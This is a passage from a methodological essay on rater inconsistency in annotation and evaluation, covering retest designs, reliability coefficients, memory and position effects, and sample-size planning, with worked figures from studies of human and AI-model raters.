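pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

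Stable pattern noise includes one rater's lasting dislike of bullet points. Occasion noise changes from one presentation to the next, for instance because the rater is tired.

A rater's severity and stable reactions affect both of their scores for an item, so they cancel when we subtract one score from the other. A retest therefore measures only occasion noise. A second rater has a different severity and different reactions, so half the mean squared difference between raters drawn at random from a pool measures level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise together. Subtracting the retest figure leaves level noise and stable pattern noise, which we separate by comparing the raters' average scores on the same items.

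*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides a full set of figures, although its raters were twelve AI models. Each model scored 977 Portuguese student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variances below combine the models' stable reactions to individual essays with their much smaller reactions to the essay questions.

| Source of variation | Variance | Same rater again | Second rater |
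|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (level noise) | 4,048 | missed | included |
| Stable reactions (stable pattern noise) | 3,716 | missed | included |
| Occasion noise | 1,877 | included | included |
| Total measured | | 1,877 | 9,641 |

The square roots of the totals are 43 and 98 points, so asking the same model again would reveal about a fifth of the variance that asking a second model reveals. Even the larger figure leaves out errors that all the models share. On average, the twelve models scored the essays 88 points below the human reference scores, a gap that comparing the models with each other could not reveal. The reference scores came from online essay-marking platforms and have errors of their own, so the 88-point difference from human practice may not all be error.

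The one-fifth share shouldn't be applied to people, because much of the models' occasion noise came from a setting that controls how random their output is, and their severity varied far more than that of trained people. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of 134,000 reviews of grant applications, likewise found that stable severity explains little of the disagreement and that most of it was pattern and occasion noise. When each reviewer scores an application only once, these two can't be told apart, so measuring how much of the disagreement was inconsistency would require a retest.

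Doherty and colleagues object to calling stable patterns noise. In their field, a rater's consistent way of weighing evidence is a "judgment policy", and differences between policies can be honest differences of opinion. This seems right for many preference labels, unless the guidelines settle which answer is better. The objection doesn't apply to occasion noise, since a rater who scores the same answer 40 and then 80 isn't applying a single policy.

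They also describe a way to estimate occasion noise without repeating any items. Researchers fit a formula that predicts a person's judgements from the features of each case, then treat whatever it doesn't predict as inconsistency. In one study they describe, 16 insurance managers judged job applicants from files with 66 pieces of information. The correlation between the formulas' predictions and the managers' judgements ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, leaving 51% to 80% of the variance unexplained. This probably overestimates occasion noise, because a manager might consistently reject anyone who combines two particular features, and the method would count that as inconsistency if the formula were too simple to include the combination. A retest avoids the problem because it doesn't require a model of how the person decides.

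### Reliability

Many studies report a reliability coefficient and not the scores themselves. Its usual interpretation comes from classical test theory, which treats each observed score as a "true score" plus a random error. The name is misleading here. For a single rater, the true score is the average, μ, that the rater would give the item over many repeats, so it includes every stable mistake. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* gives the standard definition for a case in which the true values stay the same between sessions:

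reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

The theory assumes that the random errors average zero, are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, and have the same variance at both presentations. The correlation between the two sets of scores then equals the reliability, because the two sets share only the true scores.

Reliability is a ratio, so it depends on the items as well as the rater. To get back to points on the scale, we use the standard error of measurement, which *Assessment of Reliability, Agreement, and Accuracy of Masseter Muscle Ultrasound Thickness Measurement*, a study of measurements of a jaw muscle, gives as

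standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. If SD is 20 points and the reliability is 0.64, the standard error is 20 × √(1 − 0.64) = 12 points. This standard error is the σ of the earlier equations, so under the theory's assumptions the rater's root-mean-square error is at least 12 points.

If the same rater scores responses that are closer in quality, so that the SD falls to 15 while the random errors stay the same, the standard error is still 12 points but the reliability drops to 0.36, even though the rater is just as careful. A reliability coefficient without an SD is therefore little help in judging the size of errors, and comparing coefficients from two datasets can be misleading.

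### The limit on correlation with the truth

Reliability does limit how closely scores can follow the right answers. The covariance between observed and true scores is simply the variance of the true scores, because the random errors are unrelated to them. Dividing by both standard deviations gives a correlation of

SD of true scores / SD of observed scores = √reliability

The right answers can't correlate with the observed scores any better than the true scores do, since the rest of each observed score is random. This is the attenuation result of the psychologist Charles Spearman:

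correlation with the right answers ≤ √reliability

A retest correlation of 0.64 caps the correlation between an evaluator's scores and the right answers at 0.80. The cap is higher than the retest correlation because a retest compares two noisy sets of scores, whereas the right answers contain no noise.

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same result to judge a program that predicts how safe streets feel. People rated 494 street photographs from 1 to 5. To estimate reliability, the team repeatedly split each photograph's raters into two random groups and compared the groups' average ratings. Averages of all of a photograph's ratings had a reliability of 0.525, which caps any predictor's correlation with them at about 0.72 (the paper gives 0.737). The program's correlation was 0.262, so noisy ratings explain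 only part of its poor result. A single person's rating had an estimated reliability of 0.138, which gives a cap of about 0.37. Both reliabilities come from comparing different people, so differences of opinion lower them. Retesting each person would have given a higher reliability unless all the disagreement came from individuals' ratings varying between occasions.

The 0.80 cap can fail if the rater is more accurate in one presentation than in the other. Suppose Monday's scores correlate perfectly with the right scores and Thursday's, which the rater gave when tired, correlate at 0.64. The retest correlation is also 0.64, but the average correlation with the right scores is 0.82. A weaker cap still holds if each item has one right score. The average of the two correlations with the right scores can't exceed √((1 + r)/2), where r is the retest correlation. For r = 0.64, that is 0.91. This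 cap holds because the right scores can't have a correlation above 1 with the sum of the two sets of scores, once we standardize each set.

Memory has the opposite effect to fatigue. A rater who remembers and repeats earlier scores raises the retest correlation, which makes the cap too high but still valid as an upper limit. In the extreme case, a rater who scores every response by its length can have a retest correlation of 1, and a cap of 1, even if length is unrelated to quality.

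### When every score shifts

A correlation is also unaffected when all scores shift by the same amount. Suppose a rater scores four responses 20, 40, 60 and 80 on Monday and 40, 60, 80 and 100 on Thursday. The correlation is exactly 1, even though every score rose by 20 points and the average absolute error must be at least 10. The standard error of measurement can also be unaffected by such a shift. *How many athletes are enough?*, a study of repeated fitness tests, calculates it from random variation alone, so it excludes any shift between the two trials. In the example above, all four differences are 20, so there is no random variation and the standard error is zero.

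Intraclass correlations come in versions that do and don't count such a shift. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses both to compare human and AI judges of chatbot responses:

consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE)

absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n)

For a retest, n is the number of items and k the number of presentations. MSR measures how much the items' average scores differ, MSC how much the presentations' average scores differ, and MSE the variation left over. In the example, MSR is 1,333, MSC is 800 and MSE is zero. Consistency is therefore 1, while absolute agreement is 1,333/(1,333 + 400), or 0.77.

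*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both consistency and absolute agreement, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure indicates a systematic difference, in this case between Monday's and Thursday's scores. If the rater was 20 points too generous on both days, both coefficients would be 1. Absolute agreement is also a ratio, and 0.77 looks respectable for a rater who moved every score by a fifth of the scale. The mean absolute difference, 20 points, is easier to interpret, and the minimum error follows directly from it.

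Correlation with an outside standard also fails to show how lenient or harsh a rater is. The twelve models in Sunkavalli's study all had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores of one of the harsher models. Correcting for that model's average difference from the human scores, estimated from 100 essays, cut this figure to 10%. But it also raised the share of essays wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, because the model ranked the essays differently from the human scores.

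## How to run the second presentation

The minimum error rate that researchers calculate depends partly on how they collect the second set of answers. The most familiar problem is that a rater who recognises an item can repeat the old answer from memory without judging the item again.

### Memory

Suppose a rater would change 32 of 100 answers if they judged every item afresh, but they copy a quarter of their second answers from memory. The copied answers all match the first ones, so only 24 answers change. If a share m of second answers comes from memory, then

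measured d = (1 − m) × true d

In this example, the minimum error rate falls from 16% to 12%, which is still a valid minimum but accounts for fewer of the errors. Dividing by 1 − m would correct for this if m were known. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) warn that copying can also make measurements look more reliable than they are.

The formula assumes that raters are as likely to copy an answer they would have changed as one they would have kept. But they may remember their firmest answers best, and memory would then hide fewer changes than the formula implies. A Dutch survey experiment from 1990 found something similar. Respondents who had chosen the ends of the scale were more likely to remember their answers.

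The best evidence on the size of m also comes from surveys. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) repeated an early question at the end of a web survey, about 20 minutes and 127 questions later, and asked respondents to reproduce their first answer. Sixty per cent did, but many of them may have just given their current opinion, and the researchers estimated that 17% succeeded because they remembered. Having respondents spend a minute judging whether sentences were grammatical, which was meant to disrupt memory, made no difference. If m were 0.17 for raters too, a true d of 0.32 would appear as 0.27. But these respondents were trying to remember their answers, and a rater judging an item afresh may not be.

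Asking raters which items they remember does not reliably measure m. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read ten chest X-rays and, at least 24 hours later, 12 more, half of which were follow-up X-rays of patients from the first set. They said they remembered 50.0% of the returning patients, but also 20.2% of patients they had never seen. A team that asks this question therefore needs to include some new items for comparison.

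Amidei proposes checking instead whether a rater's choices are transitive. A rater who prefers response A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If they choose C over A, at least one of the three choices is wrong, provided the responses have a correct ranking. No question appears twice, so the rater has no earlier answer to copy. However, this check gives a weaker lower bound on the rater's error rate. Someone who flips a coin for every choice contradicts themselves on only a quarter of triples. Counting one error in three choices for each of those triples gives a minimum error rate of about 8%, whereas repeating each question once would give 25%.

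### How long to wait

Leaving a gap between the two presentations gives evaluators' memory of the first one time to fade. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) found 68 experiments in two radiology journals in which memory could have affected the results, and 46 of them left a gap between viewings. Computational linguists are less careful about the interval. Of the 56 papers reviewed for *Consistency is Key*, 15 did not give enough information to work it out, and most of the others repeated items within the same session.

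Three studies of language annotation give some idea of how the interval affects d. Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, had annotators link Chinese characters to the English words that translate them, and tested their consistency after one week, two weeks and one month. Agreement between the two rounds, measured as an F-score, was 98.15%, 97.07% and 94.51%. The remainder is the share of all links, counting both rounds, that the annotator drew in only one of them, and it rose from 1.9% after a week to 5.5% after a month. The paper doesn't report the number of annotators or the amount of text for this test, so a few hard sentences could explain the trend.

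Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative words and short phrases are, on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. They presented 180 of the terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. Workers changed their score in 37% of these repeats, and the changed scores moved by an average of 1.27 points. Including the unchanged scores, the average change was about 0.47 points, so the mean absolute error was at least 0.23. Scores changed more often after longer intervals, which may be partly because the workers who came back days later differed from those who saw the term again within minutes.

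The third study varied the language as well as the time. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 30 native German speakers fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not hateful, half in each language, and to label them again two to eight weeks later. In the second round, half of the texts were in the same language as before and half were in the other. The 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check repeated 74.5% of their labels. Consistency did not fall further after the first two weeks, although the data on this are sparse.

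Raters in this study were slightly less consistent on texts repeated in the same language (72.3%) than on translated ones (76.9%). If they had been copying remembered answers, we would expect the opposite, since a text is easier to recognise when the wording is unchanged. This suggests that memory had little effect after two weeks, but the researchers consider 96 texts too few to isolate the effect of language.

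Two weeks is a reasonable default wait for factual questions, though the evidence for it is thin and Li's annotators were still becoming less consistent after that. A team that can't wait that long can still use repeats from a single session, because annotators who copy their earlier answers only lower the minimum error rate the team can infer. For preferences, a longer wait also gives people more time to change their minds, so a higher rate of changed answers (d) doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes.

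### Hiding the earlier answer

Raters who can look up their first answer may copy it. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) repeated only a few submissions and put them in different batches, so that graders would be less likely to notice a duplicate and paste in the old grade. Hiding the repeat also avoids suggesting to raters that their first answer was wrong.

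Some studies deliberately show raters the earlier annotations. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine-translated news articles, then review a set of existing marks, which they could delete, change or add to. Nobody told them whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or an AI system's. In one document per language pair, the team also added fake marks on one or two words, or parts of words, that none of three human annotators had marked.

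| Source of the marks | Kept unchanged, Chinese to English | Kept unchanged, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Another translator | 61.9% | 67.3% |
| An AI system | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Fake marks | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The median translator kept 8.8% of the fake marks in Chinese to English and 13.5% in English to German, but one translator kept 78.8%. Someone who accepts fake marks will probably also accept their own earlier mistakes, so we can't treat the 81% and 83% as the self-agreement these translators would have shown if they had marked the translations from scratch.

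The translators also added new marks when they reviewed their own work, equal to 30% of the original number in Chinese to English and 41% in English to German. Either they had missed these errors the first time or they were wrong to add them later. Most were probably missed errors, since the reviewed marks agreed better with those of a separate group of translators. Showing raters their earlier work is therefore a good way to correct labels but a poor way to measure how consistent the raters were.

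Breast screening allows a direct comparison between hiding and showing the first decision, although a different person makes the second judgement. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, when the first reader wanted to call a woman back for more tests, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they could not see that decision and in 33.0% if they could. Seeing the decision reduced disagreement about as much as an m of 0.15 would.

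### Reversing the two responses

In a pairwise format, researchers also have to decide whether to swap the left and right responses the second time. A rater who always picks the left-hand response will never change an answer if the order stays the same, and so will appear perfectly consistent. If the order is reversed, this rater will change every answer, which puts the minimum error rate at 50%, equal to their actual error rate.

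These changes are real errors when the item has a fixed correct answer, because swapping the responses' positions doesn't affect which one is better. The rule e ≥ d/2 therefore holds for reversed pairs too. The software must compare the responses the rater chose, not their positions on the screen, or it will count every consistent answer to a reversed pair as a change.

A team can measure the effect of position by reversing only half of the repeats. For one pair of responses, let p be the probability that the rater picks A when it is on the left, and q the probability when it is on the right. With independent repeats, and with A starting on each side equally often,

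d in the same order = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

d in reversed order = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The second line minus the first is (p − q)², so reversing the order can't lower the expected disagreement, and the amount it adds depends only on how far position moves the rater's choices.

*Robots in the City* (2026) repeated trials both with the images in the same positions and with their positions swapped. Its raters were two AI models, which chose between images showing a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. They made the same choice in 81% and 82% of trials when the images stayed in place, and in 74% and 75% when the images swapped sides. The 7-point difference is the average of (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of choosing an image when it is on the left and on the right. Switching sides therefore typically changed that probability by about √0.07, or 26 percentage points. *Revisiting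 LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used human raters, but it reversed every repeat and showed it at least 12 items after the original, so its data can't separate position effects from other inconsistency.

### Fatigue, learning and drift

Half of d is a minimum for the average error rate across the two presentations, but developers often use only the first set of labels. We know only that the two error rates add up to at least d. If a rater changes 32% of answers and is wrong 24% of the time in the second round because they are tired, their error rate in the first round could be as low as 8%. Learning has the opposite effect, because a rater who improves between rounds makes more of their mistakes in the first. The second session should therefore resemble the first in length, pay and time of day.

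In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on social influence in teenagers' communication, each annotator judged 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, and then the original 30 again without access to the earlier answers. The long batch in between helps annotators forget, but learning and fatigue are hard to avoid because the study compares their first judgements with their last. Someone who needed 20 texts to get used to the task, or who was exhausted by the two-hundredth, would look less consistent than they were for most of the work. Repeating texts from throughout the batch would reduce this problem.

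Raters can also change their standards between sessions. One person in the hate speech study gave the same label in both rounds only 20.0% of the time. Guessing would produce about 50%, so ordinary carelessness can't explain this. The rater may have called nearly everything hateful in one round and very little in the other. The attention checks might not have caught this, because they were all clear examples of hate speech, and a rater who marked everything hateful would have passed.

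The true-and-error check, which counts how many answers moved in each direction, would reveal a change in the rater's standard between rounds. Including a few items with known answers in both rounds, some of each type, would also show which round was less accurate. Mistakes from a change of standard need a different remedy from random slips.

### Choosing which items to repeat

Researchers who want to estimate d for a whole dataset must show raters a random sample of its items a second time. Suppose raters change their answers on 50% of hard items and 10% of easy ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. A random sample gives a d of about 0.30 and a minimum error rate of about 15%. Repeating only the hard items gives a minimum error rate of 25%, which is correct for those items but too high for the dataset.

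*Consistency is Key* used such a selection. From each of four datasets, it took 50 items on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot. Sixteen people labelled them twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. If the items had fixed correct answers, at least 12.9% of those labels were wrong, but that rate applies to disputed items and is probably too high for the full datasets. A researcher who knows what share of a dataset is disputed can still calculate a minimum for the whole dataset by assuming no errors elsewhere. If disputed items made up a fifth of the data, at least 2.6% of all labels would be wrong.

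The choice of pairs can also make raters look too consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI model chose 15 of each participant's 100 candidate pairs, favouring those in which stored facts had substantially changed the answer. None of the 75 repeated comparisons had been judged a tie the first time, whereas 18% of the judgements in the study's final dataset were ties. Participants would probably have reversed their preferences more often on a random sample of pairs, many of which would have contained nearly identical answers.

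The result also depends on who returns for the second presentation. Only ten participants took part in that retest, while the final dataset has 87. In *Consistency is Key*, 14 of the 30 people who began the experiment did not complete both rounds of all four tasks. If careless raters are more likely to drop out, d will be too low for the original group. Paying for both rounds together, after the second, might keep more raters in the study.

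### How many repeats are enough

With 51 matches in 75 comparisons, a 95% interval for the self-agreement rate runs from roughly 57% to 78%. The minimum error rate could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 22%, assuming that each participant had a settled preference. To plan a study, we can use the approximate margin of error for n repeats:

margin = 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

For a d of 0.25, this gives:

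| Margin for d | Margin for the minimum error rate | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | ±5 points | 72 |
| ±5 points | ±2.5 points | 288 |
| ±3 points | ±1.5 points | 800 |
| ±2 points | ±1 point | 1,801 |

These numbers assume that the repeats are unrelated to each other. In practice some raters are much more consistent than others, so ten repeats from one person are less informative than one repeat from each of ten people. If each rater supplies k repeats, the number needed grows by a factor of

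1 + (k − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between changes made by the same rater. Abercrombie and colleagues report enough to estimate it. Self-agreement in their study had a standard deviation of 15.7 points across raters, whereas chance alone would produce about 4.5 points with 96 texts each. That implies a ρ of about 0.12. Their 2,112 repeats from 22 people were then worth only about 170 from separate people, and the margin on the 74.5% is about 7 points instead of 2.

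If the ten participants in the memory study differed as much, the interval for their self-agreement widens to about 54% to 82%. Anyone who wants to state a minimum error rate with confidence should use the 82% end, which gives about 9%, rather than half the observed disagreement rate d, which gives 16%.

It is therefore better to recruit many raters and repeat a few items with each. With a ρ of 0.12, a margin of 3 points takes about 2,600 repeats if each rater supplies 20, but about 1,200 if each supplies five. The first plan needs about 130 raters and the second about 240. These totals include an adjustment that applies when the raters represent a larger pool. If a team only wants to know how consistent its own raters were, and repeats a random sample of every rater's work, about 800 repeats are enough without the adjustment.

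Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling. Fink and colleagues repeatedly drew readers at random with replacement, keeping each reader's ratings together, and recalculated the result each time. The spread of the results reflects the differences between readers. With only ten readers, though, even an interval based on this spread is likely to be too narrow.

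## How often raters contradict themselves

In the retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same chatbot answer in 68.0% of comparisons, so the self-disagreement rate d is 32.0%. If each participant had a settled preference in every pair, at least 16% of the judgements were wrong.

Participants could also answer "about the same". The researchers counted a match only when the participant preferred the same response in both sessions, so the 24 changes include anyone who first chose "A slightly better" and then "about the same". Those answers still contradict each other, because A can't be both better than B and no better, so the 16% minimum holds. But a change from a slight preference to a tie is less worrying than a reversal from A to B, and the researchers don't say how many of the 24 changes involved ties.

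With ties there are three possible answers, so the two-option formula for independent repeats, which would give an error rate of 20%, doesn't apply. The formula for any number of options gives 17.5%, but it assumes the same chance of error on both days. That is doubtful here, because the retest included no pairs that participants had first called a tie. If a participant finds two responses in this sample equally good, the first answer must be wrong, while the second may be right. The safer figure is therefore 16%.

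Participants who started with a strong preference were more likely to repeat it.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | d | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41.4% | 20.7% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 26.1% | 13.0% |

A slight preference could plausibly reverse. One participant had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The response written without stored facts was a question about what "them" meant. The other was a suggestion to watch one film a night, based on a guess that the participant meant a film trilogy. The participant rated the guess slightly better, but someone in a different mood might have found it presumptuous.

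The reversals of strong preferences are harder to explain. In 12 of the 46 cases where participants had called one response much better, they no longer preferred it three days later. With so few comparisons, the true d for strong preferences could be anywhere from about 16% to 40%. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could also be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +37 points.

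Some checks are even smaller. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, asked three people which of two AI-generated images conveyed a more negative mood, and repeated three of the 60 pairs, for a total of nine repeats. Even nine matches would be compatible with a true d of up to 28%.

### One person twice or two people once

The 16 people in the retest for *Consistency is Key* all labelled the same disputed items, 50 in each of four tasks, so we can compare how often they disagreed with themselves and with each other. They decided whether a text was offensive, and whether a text was positive, negative or objective. They also decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and whether an expression referred to anything, as "it" does in "it fell" but not in "it rained".

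| Task | Self-disagreement | Between-rater disagreement | Minimum error from repeats | Minimum error from different raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 25.6% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 15.9% |
| Sentiment | 30.8% | 36.4% | 15.4% | 18.2% |
| Inference | 27.4% | 41.4% | 13.7% | 20.7% |
| Reference | 19.5% | 23.8% | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| All four | 25.8% | 33.3% | 12.9% | 16.7% |

A few careless people don't explain the self-disagreement, because all 16 were about equally consistent.

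If an item has one right answer for everyone, both minimums are valid and we should use the larger. This plausibly applies to the reference task, which asks whether "it" refers to anything in a particular sentence. The minimum for that task would then be 11.9%, and the repeats would not raise it. The extra 2.1 points come from mistakes that some people make consistently and others don't.

For offensive language, whether the gap between the two columns is error may depend on the instructions. If raters are asked to record what they personally find offensive, two of them can disagree about a joke without either being wrong, so the only usable minimum for error is the 12.8% from repeats. If the instructions define offensive language and ask everyone to apply the definition, the 15.9% is a usable minimum too.

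The comparison also shows how much of the disagreement between raters is inconsistency. Suppose the 16 raters had no stable differences, so that each had the same chance of giving each answer to a given item, and their repeats were independent. Two raters would then disagree as often as one rater does across two occasions, which would still leave 25.8 of the 33.3 points of between-rater disagreement, or about three-quarters. Someone who saw labels from only one round could easily mistake most of that for differences of opinion.

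The remaining 7.5 points reflect stable differences between people. For a task with two options, this remainder equals the average of (p − q)², where p and q are two people's chances of giving a particular answer to the same item. The 6.1-point gap for offence implies that two people's chances of calling a text offensive typically differed by about 25 percentage points (√0.061). For reference, the corresponding figure is about 21 points.

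The largest gap by far, 14 points, was in the inference task, although the researchers had expected more stable differences of opinion in the social tasks (offence and sentiment) than in the linguistic ones. This is possibly because people have steady but different standards for when one sentence "follows" from another. Given "a woman is holding a guitar", a lenient rater might always accept that she is a musician, while a strict one might always refuse. Whether the lenient rater is making a mistake depends on how strictly the instructions define "follows".

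Results for individual items don't cleanly separate error from opinion. The researchers sorted the 200 items by whether self-agreement and between-rater agreement were high or low. Only 14.5% had high self-agreement and low between-rater agreement, the pattern we would expect if raters held stable but different opinions. Another 36.5% were low on both, which could have several causes. The two researchers who labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward also disagreed often, with kappa ranging from 0.47 for inference down to 0.02 for reference.

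If the items do have right answers, the minimum error rate can be raised above 16.7%, because that figure compares only pairs of raters, and 16 people judged every item. Suppose 13 of them call a text offensive and three don't. Of the 120 possible pairs of people, 39 disagree, or 32.5%, so the minimum based on pairs is half that, about 16%. But at least three of the 16 answers, or 19%, must be wrong. Counting minority answers would raise the overall minimum for these items to at least 18%. We can't do the same with the repeats, because each person saw each item only twice.

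### Scores that move by one point

People rating on a scale can contradict themselves often but only slightly. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* scored pairs of responses for overall similarity. A day later, they scored the same pairs for similarity of meaning and of form, such as layout and style. They repeated 24 ratings of each kind.

| Similarity judged | Repeated scores that changed | Minimum share of wrong scores | Different annotators more than one point apart |
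|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8 of 24 (33.3%) | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| Form | 6 of 24 (25.0%) | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Meaning | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 10.4% | 18.5% |

Raters contradicted themselves slightly more often when scoring overall similarity than when choosing between chatbot answers (32%), but the contradictions were much milder. None of the 72 repeated scores changed by more than one point, whereas two different annotators often differed by two or more. Even if we count one-point differences between annotators as zero, their overall scores differed by at least 0.44 points on average. If each pair has one right score, the mean absolute error is therefore at least 0.22 points, compared with a lower bound of 0.17 from the repeats alone.

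Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was much higher between annotators for form (0.606) than for meaning (0.329). This gap may overstate how much less reliable people are about meaning. Annotators were more than one point apart only slightly more often for meaning than for form, and they repeated their own scores about equally well for both. Alpha, like a reliability coefficient, depends on how widely the scores are spread, so part of the gap may be due to the pairs varying more in form.

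The sample is again small. With 8 changes in 24 repeats, a 95% interval for d is about 18% to 53%, so the minimum share of wrong scores could be from 9% to 27%. Annotators also scored the repeats in the same session as the originals, so they may have remembered some of their earlier scores.

### Near-duplicates in existing datasets

Researchers can avoid collecting new ratings by looking for accidental repeats in existing data. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

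Most of the inconsistent PRISM pairs were not true repeats, so these percentages can't be read as self-disagreement rates. Of these 136 pairs, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same response. In the other 71, the person had scored two different texts, and one may have been better.

The 19.9% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. An appendix reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9%, at the same similarity threshold. The reported average difference for the 683 pairs, 23.7 points, fits this higher rate much better. If only 136 of those pairs were inconsistent, they would have to differ by almost 59 points on average, even if every other pair differed by nearly 15.

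Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the AI model were all identical. These are real repeats, but the researchers had selected only cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The 44 could come from 50 identical pairs or from 5,000, so we can't use them to calculate how often raters contradict themselves. The two scores differed by 35 points on average, so if each case had one right score, the average error in these cases was at least 17.5 points.

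Some of these contradictions are probably errors. One person scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, at 89 and later at 15. Whatever the correct score is, those two ratings miss it by an average of at least 37 points. Another person gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's question. The score of 1 seems right, and 47 is hard to justify. In other cases both scores are defensible. A neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next.

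The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real opinion. They attributed 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They inferred these causes from the text being scored rather than from anything the raters said. They counted all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another. An inattentive rater with a clear opinion could have given the same scores.

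The PluriHarms rate has a different problem, because it counts some ratings as inconsistent even though they match the researchers' own judgment. The rate comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the appendix, people scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, which make up 44% of the 240 "inconsistencies".

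The three remaining pairs are better evidence, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of 281 cases, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. If the two versions deserve the same score, at least one score in each of those 29.2% is off by more than 7.5 points, so at least 14.6% of all the scores are off by that much. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 5.0% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22.2% for two requests to reverse-engineer an app, and 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

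One person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the group's average also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, so raters may have seen a real difference between the prompts that the researcher who compared them did not. One version was about ignoring alarms, while the other was a request for a plan to maximise power output. If the second sounded less malicious, some of the change reflects how people read the prompts rather than random error.

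### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that more consistent raters in PluriHarms scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than less consistent raters did. If raters who contradict themselves were systematically more lenient, averaging the scores would not cancel out their errors.

For this comparison, the researchers measured consistency across related prompts rather than repeated ones. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation they would expect from random groups of the same person's scores. A rater who gives a mild prompt about animal cruelty 30 and a graphic one 95 counts as less consistent than a rater who gives every such prompt about 95, although the first rater may be judging more carefully.

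The measure may therefore pick out strict raters. Someone who scores nearly every prompt on a harmful theme close to 100 will vary little within that theme. Dividing by the person's overall variation corrects for how much of the scale they use, but it doesn't remove this effect. The inconsistency measure has a strong negative correlation with average harm scores (−0.65), as we would expect if strictness affected both.

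The same caution applies to the claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, the researchers simulate panels of five people drawn from one half of the raters and compare their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. The verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Splitting any group into a stricter and a more lenient half would move borderline verdicts in both directions, whether or not anyone had contradicted themselves. A retest could separate inconsistency from strictness by measuring how often lenient and strict raters change their answers to identical prompts.

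### Finding the same mistakes again

Marking mistakes in a text gives raters many more ways to be inconsistent than choosing a label. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of marking mistakes in machine translations from English to German. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), specialists mark each error, classify it and say whether it is major or minor. The translation loses five points for each major error and one for each minor error. Under the paper's own method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors as major or minor without classifying them, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Two months later, the same raters judged the same documents again.

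| Agreement between a rater's two rounds | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores (Pearson) | 0.403 | 0.189 |
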